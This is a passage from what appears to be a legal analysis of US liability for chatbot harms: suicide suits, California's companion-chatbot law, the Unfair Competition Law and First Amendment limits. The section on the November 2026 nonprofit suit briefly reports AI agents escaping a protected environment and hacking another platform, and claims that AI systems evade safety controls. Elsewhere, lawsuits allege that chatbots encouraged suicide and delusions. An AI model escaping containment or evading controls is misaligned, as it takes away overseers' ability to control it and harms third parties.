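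The company replied that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its output. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

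In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. They sued over defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI answered that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

Many more people have sued since. A California man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group expects its newest cases to join a California proceeding that already combines many of the earlier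 ones.

Plaintiffs in these cases generally have to prove that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this was a substantial cause of the injury. Causation is often the hardest part to prove because many of the users were already unwell, and it is harder still when the user hurts someone else. After a mass shooting at Florida State University, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI responded that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

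A plaintiff who proves all this can recover for losses that have no price. In a California wrongful death case, a jury can award parents money for the loss of their child's love and companionship, though not for their grief. Juries set these amounts without the common unit that Melamed thought antitrust judges lacked, so two juries may value similar losses very differently.

Injury suits are much less useful for mild harm. California courts generally require serious distress before someone without a physical injury can recover for negligence, and causation becomes almost impossible to prove. Suppose 10 per cent of people who don't use a chatbot become lonely in a given year, compared with 11 per cent of otherwise similar people who do. Among 10 million users, 1.1 million become lonely, 100,000 of them because of the chatbot, and nothing distinguishes those 100,000 from the rest. Each lonely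 user has about a one in eleven chance of being among them, but a civil court normally requires a claim to be more likely true than not. All 1.1 million could lose, even though a regulator would know from the averages that the chatbot had done harm.

### California's companion-chatbot law

A legislature can avoid that problem by regulating the product directly. California did so with Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a human-like relationship over many conversations.

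The operator must have a procedure for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so a plaintiff doesn't need to put a dollar value on distress.

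The law does little for adults who become lonely or dependent. The man who stopped seeing his friends would have no claim under it if his chatbot never discussed suicide and always admitted to being an AI. An early version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The bill is evidence that a legislature will act on wellbeing without an economic test, as defenders of a narrow antitrust test recommend, but also that it may address only the harms that are easiest to see.

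### The November 2026 suit and the meaning of "unfair"

California also has a much broader statute, the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and protects consumers as well as competitors. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other non-profits used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco.

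Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. It then quotes the defendants' own executives on the danger of catastrophe. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

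- letting AI systems improve themselves
- building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may lose control of

None of the five claims is about loneliness or public knowledge. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the plaintiffs want the court to ban systems more capable than the defendants' best ones on the day of the filing, and to ban AI from running research into more capable AI. Even if they won, today's companion chatbots could still send users pleading messages. No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny reported on them the day after the filing.

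The word "unfair" could still cover harm to wellbeing, because some California courts define it broadly. For suits between competitors, the state's supreme court defined it in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) as conduct that harms competition or the policy of the antitrust laws. This definition is close to the limit in *Professional Engineers*. The court left the meaning open in consumer cases, where lower courts have used three definitions. Some weigh the harm to the victim against the usefulness of the practice, some require a violation of a policy found in a specific law, and others borrow the FTC's test. The supreme court noted the disagreement in 2020 without resolving it.

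If users sued over the pleading chatbot, a judge who weighed harm against usefulness could count loneliness as a harm without putting a dollar value on it. A judge who required the claim to rest on a specific policy could cite Senate Bill 243 if the users were suicidal, but would have less to cite for lonely adults. A judge who used the FTC's test would have to decide whether the loneliness was more than emotional impact.

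Private plaintiffs must also pass an economic test before a court applies any of these definitions. Since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. A subscriber who would not have paid $20 had she known about the pleading probably qualifies, while someone who used a free chatbot may not. The state supreme court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can qualify if it spent staff time countering a practice that threatened its mission, which may help the four non-profits. Plaintiffs who win can get their money back and an order to stop the practice, but no damages for distress, even if the court finds a chatbot unfair because it makes people lonely.

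The non-profits' own claim is harder to win than a claim about pleading would be. Hetzscholdt thinks the non-profits have credible evidence that AI systems evade safety controls, but objects that they treat an incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. A judge weighing harm against usefulness would have to compare a catastrophe of unknown probability with the value of every model the defendants might build. Two months before the filing, lawyers were urging caution about suits over AI disasters that had not happened, as the title of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say* indicates.

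### Slanted answers and the First Amendment

The laws above would do almost nothing for the town where an AI assistant's slanted answers left voters misinformed about their drinking water. To sue the developer in federal court, a resident who never used the assistant would first need standing, which means showing that the developer caused her a concrete, personal injury that a court could remedy. Living among misinformed neighbours is an injury she shares with everyone in town, and courts usually leave such complaints to elections and legislatures.

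The Supreme Court can be strict about standing, as it was in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and several social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Court held that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had also decided on their own to remove posts. The plaintiffs also argued that they were injured as listeners because they could no longer hear other people. The Court rejected this theory as far too broad without a specific connection to a particular speaker, and the resident's claim would be at least as broad.

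If she established standing, she would still have to prove that the slanted answers changed the result of the vote. That would be nearly impossible if their effect was as small as it was in the trial of covert persuasion.

The First Amendment is the larger obstacle, because it protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. If people with those injuries could not recover damages, a resident served by a slightly worse water plant is unlikely to.

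Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers get the same First Amendment protection as a book. The widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In *Garcia*, Conway allowed claims about an app's design, which would include a feature that pleads with users, but excluded claims about the ideas the app expressed. Even that ruling would not help the resident much, because a complaint about a slanted answer is mostly about ideas.

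Defamation claims can partly avoid these obstacles because the injury is personal. Someone whom an AI assistant falsely accuses of a crime can sue, but these claims are hard to win too. In 2025, a Georgia judge ruled against the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, partly because the journalist who saw the accusation had not believed it.

The other claim is false advertising. The eight states accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and they mention harm to critical thinking. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements, so a state could act against a developer that knowingly overstated its assistant's accuracy in advertising. That would correct the developer's claims about the assistant, but the assistant could go on giving the same answers.

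The Constitution limits legislatures as well as courts, so it may block new statutes, the remedy that defenders of a narrow antitrust test usually propose for any gap. California passed a law in 2024 against deceptive AI-generated content about elections, and a federal judge blocked most of it within weeks on First Amendment grounds. That protection matters because a government that could punish slanted answers about drinking water could also punish accurate ones that embarrassed it. European regulators can at least require large platforms to examine their effects on civic discourse, but an American regulator that tried this would probably face a constitutional challenge.

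### What each law covers

| Law | Severe harm to one person | Mild harm to many people | Harm to public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC unfairness test | Covered if it is a health or safety risk | Partly: lost money counts, but distress usually does not | Not covered |
| Deception suits by the FTC and states | Partly: the company must have misled customers | Partly, on the same condition | Partly: only false claims about accuracy |
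| Injury suits | Covered if the plaintiff can prove the cause | Not covered | Not covered, apart from defamation |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Partly: mainly suicide and self-harm | Partly: break reminders for minors | Not covered |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Partly: orders and refunds, but no damages | Partly: depends on the definition of "unfair" | Mostly not covered |

Whether other laws cover severe harm depends heavily on rulings that higher courts have yet to make. If an appeals court agreed with Conway that a chatbot's design is a product, injured users in several states would have stronger grounds to sue. If it decided that the First Amendment protects everything a chatbot says, many of them would lose before trial.

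For mild harm, the California Supreme Court could help by choosing the definition of "unfair" that weighs harm against usefulness. The FTC could revise its 1980 statement to count a well-measured rise in loneliness as a substantial injury, though a court might disagree. A statute against particular features would do more, because no user would have to prove that a chatbot caused their loneliness. Congress has not passed one, but Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, notes that it may now that Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, have won control.

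Public knowledge would be the hardest to protect. A statute would have a better chance in court if it required developers to provide information instead of punishing false answers. It could require them to disclose when someone has paid for a favourable mention, or to let independent researchers test their assistants' accuracy. The First Amendment also restricts what the government can force companies to say, so courts might strike down even these rules. If courts upheld them, the town would still receive no compensation for its worse water plant, but its residents could find out before the vote that the assistant's answers were unreliable.
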